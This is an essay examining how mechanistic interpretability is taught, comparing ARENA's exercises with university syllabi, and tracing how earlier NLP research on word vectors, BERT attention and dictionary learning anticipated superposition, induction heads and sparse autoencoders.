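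Time limits what students can cover more than the number of exercises does. In 2023, students had eight days for transformers and interpretability, and by 2026 they had five. In the June 2026 run, several participants reported covering only about half of the week's intended material. One asked whether ARENA should reduce its emphasis on mechanistic interpretability because the industry's priorities had shifted. The week was still the participants' favourite, chosen by 9 of the 26, and ARENA's organisers said they were considering how to improve it.

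### Exercises with known answers

McDougall's 2023 exercises come with full solutions and tests that students can run to check their code. A failed test means that the student made a mistake, not that the original claim was wrong. When researchers first looked for induction heads, an unexpected result could also have meant that the claim was wrong or that the measure was a bad one.

The usual induction score is probably reliable in a two-layer model, so a student working with one may not learn that in larger models the score also picks out some heads that make the right token less likely.

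Participants' self-ratings fit the view that ARENA mainly teaches technique. Over the June 2026 run, their confidence in mechanistic interpretability rose from 3.7 to about 6.4 out of 10, and their confidence in identifying circuits rose more, from 4.3 to 7.9. The earlier 2026 run had the same pattern, with rises from 3.7 to 7.0 and from 4.2 to 8.7. ARENA took those earlier results as evidence that the week had turned beginners into "competent practitioners". But these are people's opinions of their own skill, and someone can become much more confident at finding circuits without getting better at judging whether a published circuit is right.

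The best reply to this criticism is that students who have replicated a result can then vary the experiment. With a working toy model, they can make the features less sparse, use a different activation function or lower the SAE's penalty, and see what fails. They can't do this by only reading a survey. Kaieda, for example, has announced three further articles on ways a standard inference can go wrong: one on why GPT-2 still works after an attention head is removed, one on two tools that gave opposite results about whether a head matters, and one on an SAE that was not readable despite a reconstruction loss of zero.

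But Kaieda found many of these things by "stepping one foot outside of ARENA's exercises", with Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code helping to set up experiments. Kaieda came up with the questions and used skills and code from the exercises to investigate them. Students who are short of time, or who mainly want the tests to pass, may never go beyond the exercises. Kaieda also reported getting stuck mostly on array shapes rather than on the mathematics, which leaves less attention for whether the result is true.

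ARENA does include more open-ended work. One of the original seven exercise sets was a single task, to replicate an Anthropic paper on double descent, in which a model's errors on new data rise and then fall again. McDougall called it very open-ended, though he gave a lot of guidance. By late 2024 he had moved it to the bonus material and left it out of the version he recommended to most people. In-person students spend their last week on their own projects, and in June 2026 they also had a hackathon. People working alone online can do projects too, but have no timetable or teaching assistants to push them to do so.

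Students, however, like to know whether they are right. In June 2026, participants complained that the exercises on evaluating language models gave them less immediate feedback than earlier weeks, and only one of the 26 chose that week as a favourite. Some asked for more guidance on what makes an evaluation strong, including baselines and statistical significance. Those questions matter just as much in interpretability, but a student whose induction detector has passed its test has less reason to ask them.

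ARENA could keep the tests and add some of this uncertainty. After finding the stripe in a trained model, students could run the same detector on an untrained one. After labelling an SAE's latents, they could train another SAE on a network with random weights and label those too. If the two sets of labels scored about equally, as Heap and colleagues sometimes found, students would have to explain why their convincing labels were not evidence that the trained model had learned those features.

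## What do university courses assign, and in what order?

University lecturers usually have a whole term, so they can assign a lab article together with work that challenges it. Their courses on how neural networks work internally began before most of the lab articles existed, and the early courses covered quite different material.

### Before the circuits articles

In January 2020, about six weeks before *Zoom In* appeared, researchers mostly from MIT and Harvard taught *Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks*, a short MIT course for up to 30 students. It had seven classes with practical exercises and dealt with networks that had already finished training.

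In the opening exercise, students worked with Decoy MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits with a grey patch in a corner. The patch's shade indicates the digit in the training images but not in the test images. A network can learn to rely on the patch instead of the digit, and someone who knows only its training accuracy won't notice. The next class covered ways to find which parts of an input a prediction depends on. One of them, RISE, hides random parts of an image and records how the network's answer changes.

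The third class was the closest to what later courses teach. Students read about probes and Network Dissection, which matches single units in a vision network to labelled objects in images. Olah's earlier work on visualising features was optional. In the fourth class, students learned that networks may rely on features people can't perceive. This finding later led survey writers to disagree about what a feature is. The remaining classes covered fairness, interactive tools and explanations in ordinary language.

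Courses didn't quickly replace this material with the lab articles. In autumn 2022, about six months after the induction-heads article was published, a seminar at the University at Buffalo (2022) began with a survey of post-hoc methods, which explain the predictions of a trained model. It then covered a dispute about whether a model's attention weights explain its predictions.

The Bau Lab, led by David Bau, one of the MIT course's instructors, later reused the course's abbreviation, SIDN, on a teaching site. This site does cover induction heads. Of the six arguments Olsson and colleagues made in the original article, it highlights the one about timing, although their ablations gave stronger evidence for small models.

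### Ten recent courses

The table below compares ten courses with public web pages. Nine ran in the 2025–26 academic year, and Columbia's page gives no year. The sample isn't representative, because many instructors share their readings only with enrolled students, and those who publish them may be more involved in this research than most. Nine of the ten are in the United States.

Stanford and Northeastern each have two courses. Stanford first offered CS 221M, on mechanistic interpretability, in spring 2026. Ganguli's Stanford course, Applied Physics 293, has a reading list of well over a hundred items, far more than students could read in a term. In Northeastern's *Neural Mechanics* (2026), students work in teams with a doctoral student from another field and try to write a publishable paper. Northeastern's *Actionable Interpretability* (CS 7180, 2026) covers how to make interpretability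 methods useful in practice.

The other courses are just as varied. UChicago covers interpretability, alignment and AI agents in a single course. Boston University's CS 599 is a seminar that starts with a 1986 paper on backpropagation, the standard way to train a network. *Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Geva and Gottesman, 2025) provides the schedule and exercises for a Tel Aviv University course that imitates a research group. UC Berkeley's *AI Interpretability* (2026) is a reading group that some students can take for credit. The University of Maryland's *CMSC848R* (2025), a graduate seminar, gives its topics in order but lists the papers separately. Hewitt's *COMS 6975*, a doctoral seminar at Columbia, begins with three weeks of technical review, after which students present papers.

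| Course | Induction-heads article | *Toy Models* | An SAE article | A survey | A critique or negative result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stanford, CS 221M | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ganguli, Applied Physics 293 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, several | Yes |
| Northeastern University, Neural Mechanics | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on probes |
| Northeastern University, CS 7180 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, including on SAEs |
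| UChicago | In part | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on stored facts |
| Hewitt, Columbia COMS 6975 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Boston University, CS 599 | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, on attention and probes |
| Geva and Gottesman, Tel Aviv | Optional | No | Yes | Optional | Optional |
| UMD, CMSC 848R | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
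| UC Berkeley | No | No | Yes | Yes, in part | Yes |

Three rows, including CS 221M, which names papers for only one class, contain almost no information about readings. Of the other seven courses, six list an article about SAEs, five list the induction-heads article in some form, and three list *Toy Models*. Only UChicago and Applied Physics 293 list all three.

The six courses do not all assign the same SAE article. UChicago, UC Berkeley and Applied Physics 293 assign *Towards Monosemanticity*, which studies a one-layer model. Tel Aviv assigns the paper by Cunningham and colleagues, and Boston University assigns the one by Marks and colleagues, about an attempt to use SAE latents to build circuits. CS 7180 lists an article as "Extracting interpretable features", which is probably *Scaling Monosemanticity*.

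One paper from outside Anthropic appears in all seven lists. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) uses causal tracing to look for where a model stores facts. McDougall left causal tracing out of ARENA, so university lecturers evidently choose topics by different criteria. They may value a paper that shows students a complete argument, from locating a fact in the model to changing it, even if fewer researchers now use the method.

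They also treat this paper more critically than the lab articles. UChicago pairs it with "What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?", and CS 7180 with "Should We Really Edit Language Models?" Tel Aviv and Applied Physics 293 list a paper on whether the place where causal tracing finds a fact is also the best place to edit it. Only CS 7180 and Applied Physics 293 list work that directly questions how well SAEs perform. None of the seven lists the experiments by Yin and Steinhardt, the best available test of what induction heads contribute to few-shot learning.

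### Where UChicago tells students to stop

For its class on transformer circuits in April 2026, UChicago assigned parts of two lab articles: *A Mathematical Framework* up to the start of its section on two-layer transformers, and the induction-heads article "through 'Arguments'". The second instruction most naturally means stopping after the section that introduces the six arguments, before the first of them, but a student who took it to include all six would read much more.

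Students assigned the shorter reading still get most of the caveats, because Olsson and colleagues put them early. In that portion, they call their evidence preliminary and indirect, distinguish the two measures of in-context learning, and admit that their earlier definition of an induction head was vague. They also say that real heads pass the behavioural test to varying degrees, and that they can't yet prove mechanistically that induction heads match similar tokens, not only identical ones. The introduction to their arguments has the table grading their evidence by model size, and there they call the overall case "relatively strong, though not conclusive".

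Students who stop at the assigned point mainly miss the reasons for those grades, so they have little basis for deciding whether to share the researchers' confidence. They learn that the evidence for large models could be confounded, but the discussion of particular alternatives comes later, at the end of the first argument and again in the sixth. They also don't reach the ablations, in which the experimenters held the attention patterns fixed, or the section on unexplained "curiosities" in the findings.

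The limit on the earlier article has a different effect, because the assigned part includes several caveats. In it, Elhage and colleagues call leaving out MLP layers "a major weakness of our work" and warn that they remained a very long way from reverse-engineering large models. They also say that they ignored biases and layer normalisation, which rescales activations, and explain why they considered these omissions superficial.

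The unassigned part contains the detailed account of how induction heads work, including a diagram that was later corrected. UChicago's students therefore don't see the faulty diagram or the calculations that show how one head's output enters another head's keys. Instead, they read a verbal description of the two heads in the later article. They also read, in the summary at the start of the earlier article, that induction heads can explain in-context learning in small models.

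UChicago's reading list had the paper on function vectors a week before this class. Students who read both papers could notice that they measure in-context learning differently. They have some reason to look for such things, because the course has quizzes on the readings and an exercise called "Roast or Toast", in which students either criticise a paper or propose an extension of it.

### A course about causal claims

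Stanford's CS 221M has five weeks of lectures with code notebooks, then four weeks of guest lectures. The first five weeks cover model behaviour, then probes, then three weeks of causal methods. The course description mentions SAEs, but the schedule has no lecture dedicated to them. Superposition and induction heads are not named in the schedule.

Causal abstraction, one of the main topics, tests whether a network carries out a simple algorithm that a researcher has proposed. Suppose a model can add three numbers. The researcher thinks it adds the first two before adding the third, and guesses which activations hold the intermediate sum. The researcher can test this with an interchange intervention.

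1. Give the model 1, 2 and 3, for which the intermediate sum is 3 and the answer is 6.
2. Give it 4, 5 and 6, for which the intermediate sum is 9, and record the candidate activations.
3. Run 1, 2 and 3 again, but put in the recorded activations from the other run.
4. Compare the answer with the algorithm's prediction, which is now 9 + 3 = 12.

If the model answers 12, and the same pattern holds over many pairs of inputs, that is evidence that those activations hold the sum and that the model uses it. If the answer is 9, the activations may carry only the first number, because 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If it stays at 6, the model probably isn't using them for this purpose. This test checks what the activations contributed to the output, whereas ordinary activation patching shows only that they mattered.

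A student could apply the same reasoning to an SAE latent. A label based only on the inputs that activate the latent wouldn't be enough, because changing the latent would also have to change the answer in the way the label predicts. This kind of test can mislead, though. The papers listed for the lecture on automated methods include some on distributed alignment search, which looks for a direction in activation space that makes the test succeed. With enough freedom to search, a researcher may find a direction that changes the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use. Makelov and colleagues described this problem in a paper that CS 7180 assigns in a class called "Complications" and Applied Physics 293 lists together with a published reply.

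Stanford's *CS 221M Mechanistic Interpretability Syllabus* gives 75% of the grade to a final project. Students reproduce a key figure from a published paper and write an explanation that a classmate could follow. Graders assess whether the students reproduced the figure and whether the explanation is readable. This has some of the same drawback as ARENA's tests, since a figure that fails to reproduce may reveal a problem with the paper. But each group has a doctoral or industry researcher as a mentor, who can help tell whether the problem is in the students' work or the paper.

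### Validation in "Neural Mechanics"

The course plan in the Bau Lab's *Week 0* notes for Northeastern's "Neural Mechanics" lists SAEs and validation among the methods for weeks 2 to 8, and skepticism among the advanced topics for weeks 9 to 11. The schedule on the course's home page has no class under any of those three names.

Northeastern University did keep much of the substance in other classes. Week 3 covers how to build evaluations, and the class on circuits has a reading on faithfulness, or whether a proposed circuit accounts for what the model does. The class on probes includes "methodological pitfalls" and a paper by Hewitt and Liang on control tasks, which give each word a random label and train a probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real property minus its accuracy on the random labels. A probe that scores 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels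 has a selectivity of only 5 percentage points, so it may just be good at memorising words. If it scores 60% on the random labels, the 95% is much better evidence about the model.

Courses have taught this paper for longer than any of the three ideas. It was an optional reading at MIT in January 2020, and Boston University assigned it in 2025. Hewitt now teaches the Columbia seminar. Students can run the paper's control experiment on their own results, and the "Neural Mechanics" projects require them to train a probe in the same week.

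The course explains in-context learning differently from most surveys. The Bau Lab notes use the term to mean few-shot learning and explain it with function vectors, and induction heads don't appear in the schedule. Yin and Steinhardt's results support this choice for few-shot learning, but students won't learn about the other measure of in-context learning, for which induction heads matter more.

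The class on steering lists a reading called "Superposition", which seems to be *Toy Models*. Most lecturers use superposition to introduce SAEs, but it also suits a class on steering, because steering relies on directions and superposition is one reason a concept may correspond to a direction instead of a neuron.

The notes also describe an experiment in which Bau and colleagues used an image generator to make a picture of a bedroom with a lamp, then removed each of about 9,000 neurons in turn and measured the effect on the pixels the lamp lit. One neuron turned lights on and off in many other pictures too. The researchers began with an effect and searched for its cause, while someone inspecting SAE latents begins with a candidate cause and must still find out what it does. Students who study the lamp experiment first may find it easier to see why a label isn't enough to establish what a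 latent does.

### Three ideas in one lecture

*Interpretability* (Minneker, 2026), a lecture at the University of Washington on 26 February, covers superposition, induction heads and sparse dictionary learning in one session, along with probes, steering, deployment and regulation. When a lecture covers this much, the wording of each slide matters more, since students may have no other reading on the subject.

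The slide on induction heads describes their circuit as "the mechanistic basis of in-context learning", without specifying a model size or a kind of in-context learning. A smaller caption inside the diagram is more accurate, describing the circuit as "a key mechanism for pattern-copying" in-context learning. The slide is headed "One-layer circuit motifs", although an induction head needs information from an earlier layer.

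The diagram also misplaces the previous-token head. For the pattern A B … A, it shows this head acting at the second A instead of at B. A later slide correctly states that the induction head reads the earlier head's output through its keys, but a student who copied the diagram would have a circuit that doesn't work.

The lecture covers superposition in one sentence, on the slide about SAEs: "Models encode more features than they have dimensions, causing features to overlap." The sentence doesn't include the word "hypothesis" or mention toy networks. The lecture's references don't include *Toy Models*, so a student who wanted to check the claim would have to find its source through an SAE article.

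Minneker introduces SAEs as one of the tools for models too large to trace by hand, which was not the original researchers' reason for introducing them. Before presenting these tools, Minneker counts the pairs of attention heads that can interact. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 heads and so about 10,000 pairs, while a Llama model with 70 billion parameters has 5,120 heads and about 13 million pairs. On the SAE slide, Minneker credits Bricken and colleagues with finding thousands of features in "Claude's MLP layers", but they studied a one-layer transformer, not Claude.

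The last part of the lecture, "Honest Assessment", is more cautious. It lists as open questions whether SAEs fully resolve superposition and how to verify that a circuit is the real mechanism. Students vote on whether claims such as "SAE features correspond to human-interpretable concepts" have solid evidence, remain open or are wishful thinking. But the lecture calls SAEs a breakthrough for handling superposition and cites none of the 2025 comparisons in which simpler methods did better.

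One slide ranks types of evidence, with causal interventions at the top and correlational observations near the bottom. Students could use this ranking to correct the slide on induction heads if they also looked up the original article, because its evidence for large models belongs near the bottom.

Other lecturers have covered these ideas in a single session, but not always in this order. In *Lecture 14* of a natural language processing course at the University of Minnesota, Peters went from superposition to SAEs and then used induction heads to introduce circuits. The University of Cambridge (2026) announced that Arthur Conmy of Google DeepMind would explain in a March 2026 seminar what superposition means mathematically and "why we think it occurs" in modern language models, which leaves the explanation tentative.

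### Surveys as course reading

UC Berkeley's reading group began with the review by Bereska and Gavves, but assigned only sections 1, 2 and 6 to 8. The section on core concepts, which has boxes defining a feature and presenting superposition as a hypothesis, was optional. The group thus used the review mainly to discuss what interpretability is for and where it falls short. Two weeks later it read *Zoom In*, so participants could learn the idea of a feature from the original researchers.

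Ganguli's list for Applied Physics 293 starts with 13 review articles, including those by Rai and colleagues, Bereska and Gavves, and Ferrando and colleagues. Opinion pieces, roadmaps and other people's lists of papers come next, and the original lab articles appear much further down. A student who reads the list in order will meet several conflicting definitions of a feature before reading any of the research that prompted them, and so may be less inclined to treat one definition as settled.

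Ganguli's list also includes a correction, a post called "Some common confusion about induction heads", under *A Mathematical Framework*, where someone who has come only for that article is most likely to see it.

Northeastern University's CS 7180 assigns the survey *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* at the end of its methods section, after the induction-heads article, an SAE article and several critiques, so students can compare the survey with papers they know. The survey of SAEs by Shu and colleagues is a bonus reading for the SAE class. The course "Neural Mechanics" assigns a text listed as "Primer", probably the one by Ferrando and colleagues, in its first week on methods, when students need shared terms. The Tel Aviv course lists a survey of attention heads as optional reading for the week on that topic.

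CS 7180 also comes closest to the kind of exercise ARENA lacks. For the SAE class, students read results on a trained model alongside the experiment by Heap and colleagues on networks with random weights. In many classes, one student must present the readings' strengths and another their weaknesses, and these roles count towards 40% of the grade. These classes therefore require critical reading even when that week's list includes no critique.

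### Who teaches

Companies that do this research also help teach it. Goodfire, an interpretability company, supplied the course manager for Stanford's CS 221M and one of its four instructors, Atticus Geiger. The guest lecturers included Nanda from Google DeepMind and Lindsey from Anthropic. Stanford received more than 200 applications for the course, far more than it expected.

Three Goodfire researchers had already lectured in Applied Physics 293 in autumn 2025, and Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* gives the timings of their talks. In Jack Merullo's lecture on mechanisms that recur across models, induction heads are "a classic motif" and take up less than three minutes, followed by 36 minutes on a single GPT-2 circuit. Ekdeep Singh Lubana used in-context learning as his main example, but according to the outline he explained it by how a model's representations change over a prompt. These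 researchers seem to treat induction heads as background knowledge, which makes it easy to overlook what the original evidence did and didn't show.

Company staff can tell students about methods and failures that haven't reached the literature. They also have a reason to present their own approach favourably, and Geiger's work is among the few readings that CS 221M names. But academics teach their own work too. "Neural Mechanics" teaches function vectors as its account of in-context learning, and Eric Todd, who led that research, was a guest lecturer. The Tel Aviv list includes several papers that Geva co-wrote. Students in any of these courses would benefit from at least one reading by someone who disagrees with their lecturer.

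### Home disciplines

Lecturers in language processing tend to teach a model part by part. At Tel Aviv, Geva and Gottesman move from attention heads to MLP layers and then to a week called "Neurons (are they the right unit?)". One of that week's main papers is *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, which looks for signs of superposition in working language models. SAEs follow a week later. Students therefore learn about superposition without reading *Toy Models*, and the evidence they see bears more directly on the models they will use.

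The induction-heads article is optional there, but "What needs to go right for an induction head?" is a main paper in a later week on training. Wiegreffe's course at Maryland has classes on linearity and on neurons, then spends two classes on superposition and SAEs under the heading "other units of analysis for probing". Wiegreffe's 2024 tutorial slides didn't mention superposition by name.

The physics course has the widest range of sources. Ganguli opens the technical readings with models of the brain and later links transformers to Hopfield networks, which physicists developed as models of memory. A modern Hopfield network compares a query with every stored pattern and returns a softmax-weighted average of the patterns. An attention head does nearly the same calculation with the earlier tokens in a text. Seen this way, an induction head is a memory lookup with the current token as the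 query, and how many patterns such a memory can hold becomes a problem in statistical physics.

At UC Berkeley, two statisticians and a philosopher organised the reading group around the question of which claims about a model are "meaningful, useful, and reliable". They planned the week on SAEs to come after a week on causal scrubbing, which tests a hypothesis by replacing every activation that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, and a week on causal abstraction. Participants who followed that order would know what a causal test looks like before they read *Towards Monosemanticity*. UChicago students, who read it in the sixth class, would have had to work that out mainly from the papers on attention and stored facts.

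## How much earlier research did the standard account leave out?

Much of the teaching material on the three ideas begins with *Zoom In* in 2020 or with Anthropic's first article in 2021. By then, researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had spent several years studying the insides of language models. Some of them complain that newcomers never hear about that work and credit the lab articles with older ideas.

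In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) set out this complaint in detail. They observe that popular tutorials and guides often start their account of language models in 2021 or 2022. Two of their three examples are by or with Neel Nanda, so the observation may not hold for teaching in general. Some university teachers go back much further. Bau's class on how networks represent information (*Geometry of Distributed Representations*, 2024) covered Hinton and McClelland, who worked on the subject in the 1980s.

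### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Whether the standard history of mechanistic interpretability leaves out earlier research depends on what the term covers. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four uses of it. The table shows how each applies to two typical studies. In one, NLP researchers in 2019 describe which words a model's attention heads attend to. In the other, AI safety researchers in 2024 label SAE latents from the inputs that activate them most.

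| Use of "mechanistic" | What it covers | Attention patterns, 2019 | SAE labels, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow technical | Research that finds causal mechanisms inside a model | No | No |
| Broad technical | Any description of a model's internals | Yes | Yes |
| Narrow cultural | Work by the community that formed around the circuits articles | No | Yes |
| Broad cultural | All research on interpreting AI | Yes | Yes |

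Only the narrow cultural use separates the two studies, and it does so by who carried them out.

Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish work on circuits from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affected a network's answer. Looking inside the network was a departure for image research at the time, but NLP researchers were already looking inside language models when Olah and his colleagues turned to them in 2021. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the newcomers' goals and methods as "a direct continuation of the existing field".

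The boundary of mechanistic interpretability was hard to draw. In a 2022 guide, Nanda wrote that the field "feels distinct" and pointed to its culture and research taste. He counted activation patching as mechanistic, but not the paper he credited with the technique, Meng and colleagues' work on locating and editing facts. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, two other groups had already used the technique in 2020.

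The causal meaning is still in use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), a position paper, defines the field partly by its search for causal mechanisms, and *MIB* (2025), a benchmark, tests whether methods can locate and causally validate them. Some researchers also require an unbroken causal path from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that induction heads alone would fail this standard. A full explanation would also have to show how the model recognises a repeated pattern and how it gets from the attended token to a prediction.

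### Two communities

The two groups had few chances to meet. NLP researchers had run a workshop on interpretability since 2018, and their main conference added a track for it in 2020. Until mid-2023, the newer community mostly shared its research on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some of its members argued against publishing at all, because they feared their findings would speed up the development of dangerous AI. Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know this community was growing, and its members may have taken the NLP researchers' silence for lack of interest.

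Saphra and Wiegreffe rely mainly on social media posts for evidence of the resulting frustration. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of the NLP workshop, complained that one paper had ignored about five years of relevant work. Others accused the newer community of reinventing or rediscovering existing tools. But the specific complaints are about probes, the geometry of representations, word meaning and ways of controlling models. None is about superposition, induction heads or SAEs, so the evidence shows that researchers were annoyed but not which of these three ideas were already known. Saphra and Wiegreffe also come from the older community.

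### Dictionary learning before sparse autoencoders

Sparse dictionary learning came to language models from neuroscience. In 1996, Olshausen and Field learned a sparse code from photographs of natural scenes, and its directions resembled the patterns that cells in the visual cortex respond to.

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2015), in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations*, applied sparse coding to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. For each word vector x, they looked for a sparse list a and a shared dictionary D that minimised

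‖x − Da‖² + λ Σ |a_i| + τ‖D‖².

The reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty are the same as in an early SAE. The remaining term keeps the dictionary's directions at a length of about 1, which SAE researchers usually enforce directly. For one set of word vectors, Faruqui and colleagues turned each word's 300 numbers into 3,000, of which 91% were zero.

They also tested whether people could understand the sparse dimensions. They showed judges four words that scored highly on one dimension and an intruder that didn't, such as "naval, industrial, technological, marine, identity". The judges found the intruder 57% of the time for the original dimensions and 71% of the time for the sparse ones. Guessing would give 20%, so the original dimensions already looked fairly meaningful. Researchers later needed this kind of comparison for SAE latents.

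Word vectors of this kind are fixed, so "left" has the same vector in every sentence. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (2021), Yun, Chen and colleagues, including Olshausen, extended the method to a transformer, where a word's activations depend on the words around it. They learned a single dictionary for activations from all 12 layers of BERT.

One direction responded to "left" as a verb but not to its other meanings. A simple classifier using only this direction's activation in the fourth layer separated the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5%, compared with 96.3% for a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech. The comparison gives the direction an advantage, because Yun and colleagues fitted the classifier to this one word. Another direction responded to converted measurements, such as "56 inches (140 cm)". A third responded to repeated passages,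 whatever their content. Yun and colleagues left open how attention produced this response. Elhage and colleagues described induction heads nine months later.

To check their labels, they edited the text and measured the activations again. One direction that responded to strings of adjectives had an activation of 9.5 on the original sentence, 9.2 with different adjectives, 5.3 with most of the adjectives masked and 0 on an unrelated sentence. This is good evidence about what activates the direction, but they didn't change its activation and observe BERT's output, so it isn't good evidence about whether BERT uses the direction.

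Yun and colleagues used a sparse dictionary to find readable directions in a transformer before *Towards Monosemanticity* did. They trained their dictionary in about two days on a single consumer graphics card. The main technical change in *Towards Monosemanticity* was the sparse autoencoder's one-step encoder, which replaced a search of up to 1,000 steps for each activation. Templeton and colleagues later worked at a far larger scale and also intervened on individual latents.

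### Superposition before the toy model

The word "superposition" is also older than the circuits articles. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, wrote that the senses of an ambiguous word "reside in linear superposition" in its vector. "Tie", for example, can mean a piece of clothing or a drawn match. Under a simplified model of how people produce text, they proved that the word's vector is approximately a weighted average of the vectors that its senses would have if they were separate words. The weights are each sense's share of the occurrences. If 60% of the uses are about clothing and 40% about matches,

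v(tie) ≈ 0.6 v(clothing sense) + 0.4 v(match sense).

Arora and colleagues tested this by merging random pairs of words into invented ones, so they knew each invented word's two "senses" in advance. They compared its vector with the predicted average, using a measure that equals 1 when two vectors point the same way. For one common type of word vector, the score was 0.91 with up to 1,000 merged pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

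"Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy" used sparse coding to recover word senses from ordinary word vectors. It found about 2,000 directions, called atoms of discourse, and represented each word with only a few of them. Word vectors usually have a few hundred dimensions, so the paper already described them as sparse combinations of more directions than dimensions.

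But the mixing has a different cause in word vectors than in the toy model by Elhage and colleagues. A word vector mixes senses because training averages over all the word's uses, and the mixture is the same in every sentence. In the toy model, features come and go with the input, and the network learns overlapping directions because it has too few dimensions. Unlike Arora and colleagues, Elhage and colleagues also explained when the overlap is useful, included a ReLU that removes interference, and studied computation on features in superposition.

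Distributed representation, in which a pattern over several units represents something instead of a single dedicated unit, is older still. Barez and colleagues trace it to two works from 1986. One, by Hinton and colleagues, explains how it works, and the other, by Hinton, shows that networks can learn such representations. In the second, a network learned the relationships in two family trees, and some of its units came to encode properties such as a person's nationality or generation.

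In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) uses examples from a 1989 article by Thorpe to explain that this is not quite superposition. Suppose a network has to represent 16 coloured shapes, made up of four shapes in four colours each.

| Code | Neurons needed | What a neuron represents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Local | 16 | One coloured shape, such as a red circle |
| Compositional | 8 | One colour or one shape |
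| Dense | 4 | Nothing by itself, since each object is a pattern over all four |

Thorpe arranged such codes on a spectrum from local to distributed. Olah argues that the two ways of saving neurons trade off against each other. The compositional code saves neurons because any colour can combine with any shape, and it still lets the next layer easily read off "red". The dense code saves more by using every available pattern, just as four binary digits can represent 16 numbers, but a linear readout then cannot identify most colours or shapes. Olah counts only the dense code as superposition. By this distinction, Hinton's units for nationality and generation are mainly an example of composition, so he did not describe superposition in 1986.

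### What the original article acknowledged

Elhage and colleagues wrote in the introduction to *Toy Models* that "Feature superposition isn't a novel idea". They related it to distributed codes in neuroscience and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a list of numbers, most of them zero, from a smaller set of measurements. A reader's notes on the article, titled *Notes from the original paper*, list earlier works on superposition to follow up, including those by Arora and colleagues and by Thorpe.

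Elhage and colleagues claimed only that they knew of no earlier unambiguous demonstration of feature superposition in a neural network, not that the idea was theirs. They said that superposition was the "ground truth" in their toy networks rather than an interpretation applied afterwards. Their claim seems fair, because although the test Arora and colleagues ran with invented words also had a known answer, it examined a fixed table of vectors rather than a network's response to changing inputs.

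Olah was equally cautious in the 2023 note. He claimed no novelty for the distinction between composition and superposition, said that researchers in other fields might well have made it before, and asked readers for references. So it was later accounts of superposition that left out the credit to earlier work. Teachers who present dictionary learning as an invention of 2023 make the same omission, since Cunningham and colleagues had acknowledged its older origins.

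### Attention heads in 2019

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, examined all 144 attention heads in a version of BERT. They treated the word each head attended to most as its prediction. One head linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for a baseline that always guessed a word at the best fixed distance. Another linked words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy, compared with 51.7% for the baseline. For nouns that modify other nouns, the best head barely beat the baseline, with 70.4% accuracy compared with 70.2%.

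Clark and colleagues also found four heads that gave, on average, more than half their attention to the previous token, which is what the earlier head in an induction circuit does. Many heads attended to a separator token when their usual function didn't apply, and the paper interpreted this as a way of doing nothing. The rule that Scherlis later tested for induction heads has a similar fallback.

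By 2020, plotting attention patterns was common enough that *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) introduced a way to sort heads automatically, and diagonal stripes were a familiar result. Students who look for a stripe in ARENA's exercises are using this earlier technique to find induction heads.

The important addition was the connection between heads. Clark and colleagues could say where a previous-token head attended, but not what a later head did with the information. Elhage and colleagues traced that connection through the weights, and Olsson and colleagues used ablations to measure how much induction heads contributed. Saphra and Wiegreffe complain that predecessors were neglected, but they also credit the discovery of induction heads with moving the field from single heads to interactions between pairs.

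### How surveys responded

Rai and colleagues adopted the broad technical definition of mechanistic interpretability, which includes any description of a model's internals. They reported the criticism that many studies in the field are "not new", and urged researchers to draw more on related work from outside it. But they gave no examples of their own, relying on Saphra and Wiegreffe. They also called *Zoom In* one of the earliest studies in mechanistic interpretability. This is hard to reconcile with their definition, since they acknowledged that probing and attention analysis came before the field had its name.

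Barez and colleagues included much more of the earlier research. Their history goes back to Minsky and Papert's 1969 analysis of what certain networks could compute, and they say that SAEs build directly on decades of work in sparse coding. The works they cite for this include Olshausen and Field, but not the papers on word vectors or on BERT. A student reading this passage would learn that the method came from elsewhere, but not that researchers had already tried it on language.

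For circuits, they claim only a resemblance to 1990s research on recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time. Researchers extracted finite automata from these networks. A finite automaton is a small set of states with rules for moving between them. For example, the automaton for a network that checks whether a string contains an even number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd", and each 1 switches between them. The automaton is a readable algorithm taken from a trained network, as a circuit is meant to be. But it doesn't identify which heads or neurons carry out each step, which is much of what a circuit adds.

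These corrections are not independent. Saphra co-wrote both *Mechanistic?* and the survey by Barez and colleagues, and Rai and colleagues took their criticism from *Mechanistic?*.

### Was the newer work more than a new vocabulary?

Defenders of the circuits articles can reply that the articles supplied a common vocabulary, causal tests and scale. The vocabulary did connect separate results. Arora and colleagues explained ambiguous words, and Yun and colleagues looked for readable directions, but Elhage and colleagues used superposition to link polysemantic neurons, rare features and the search for a larger set of directions. Students can learn this as one argument, which helps explain why it became standard. However, the words were mostly borrowed, and a new label can make it harder to find older work under another name.

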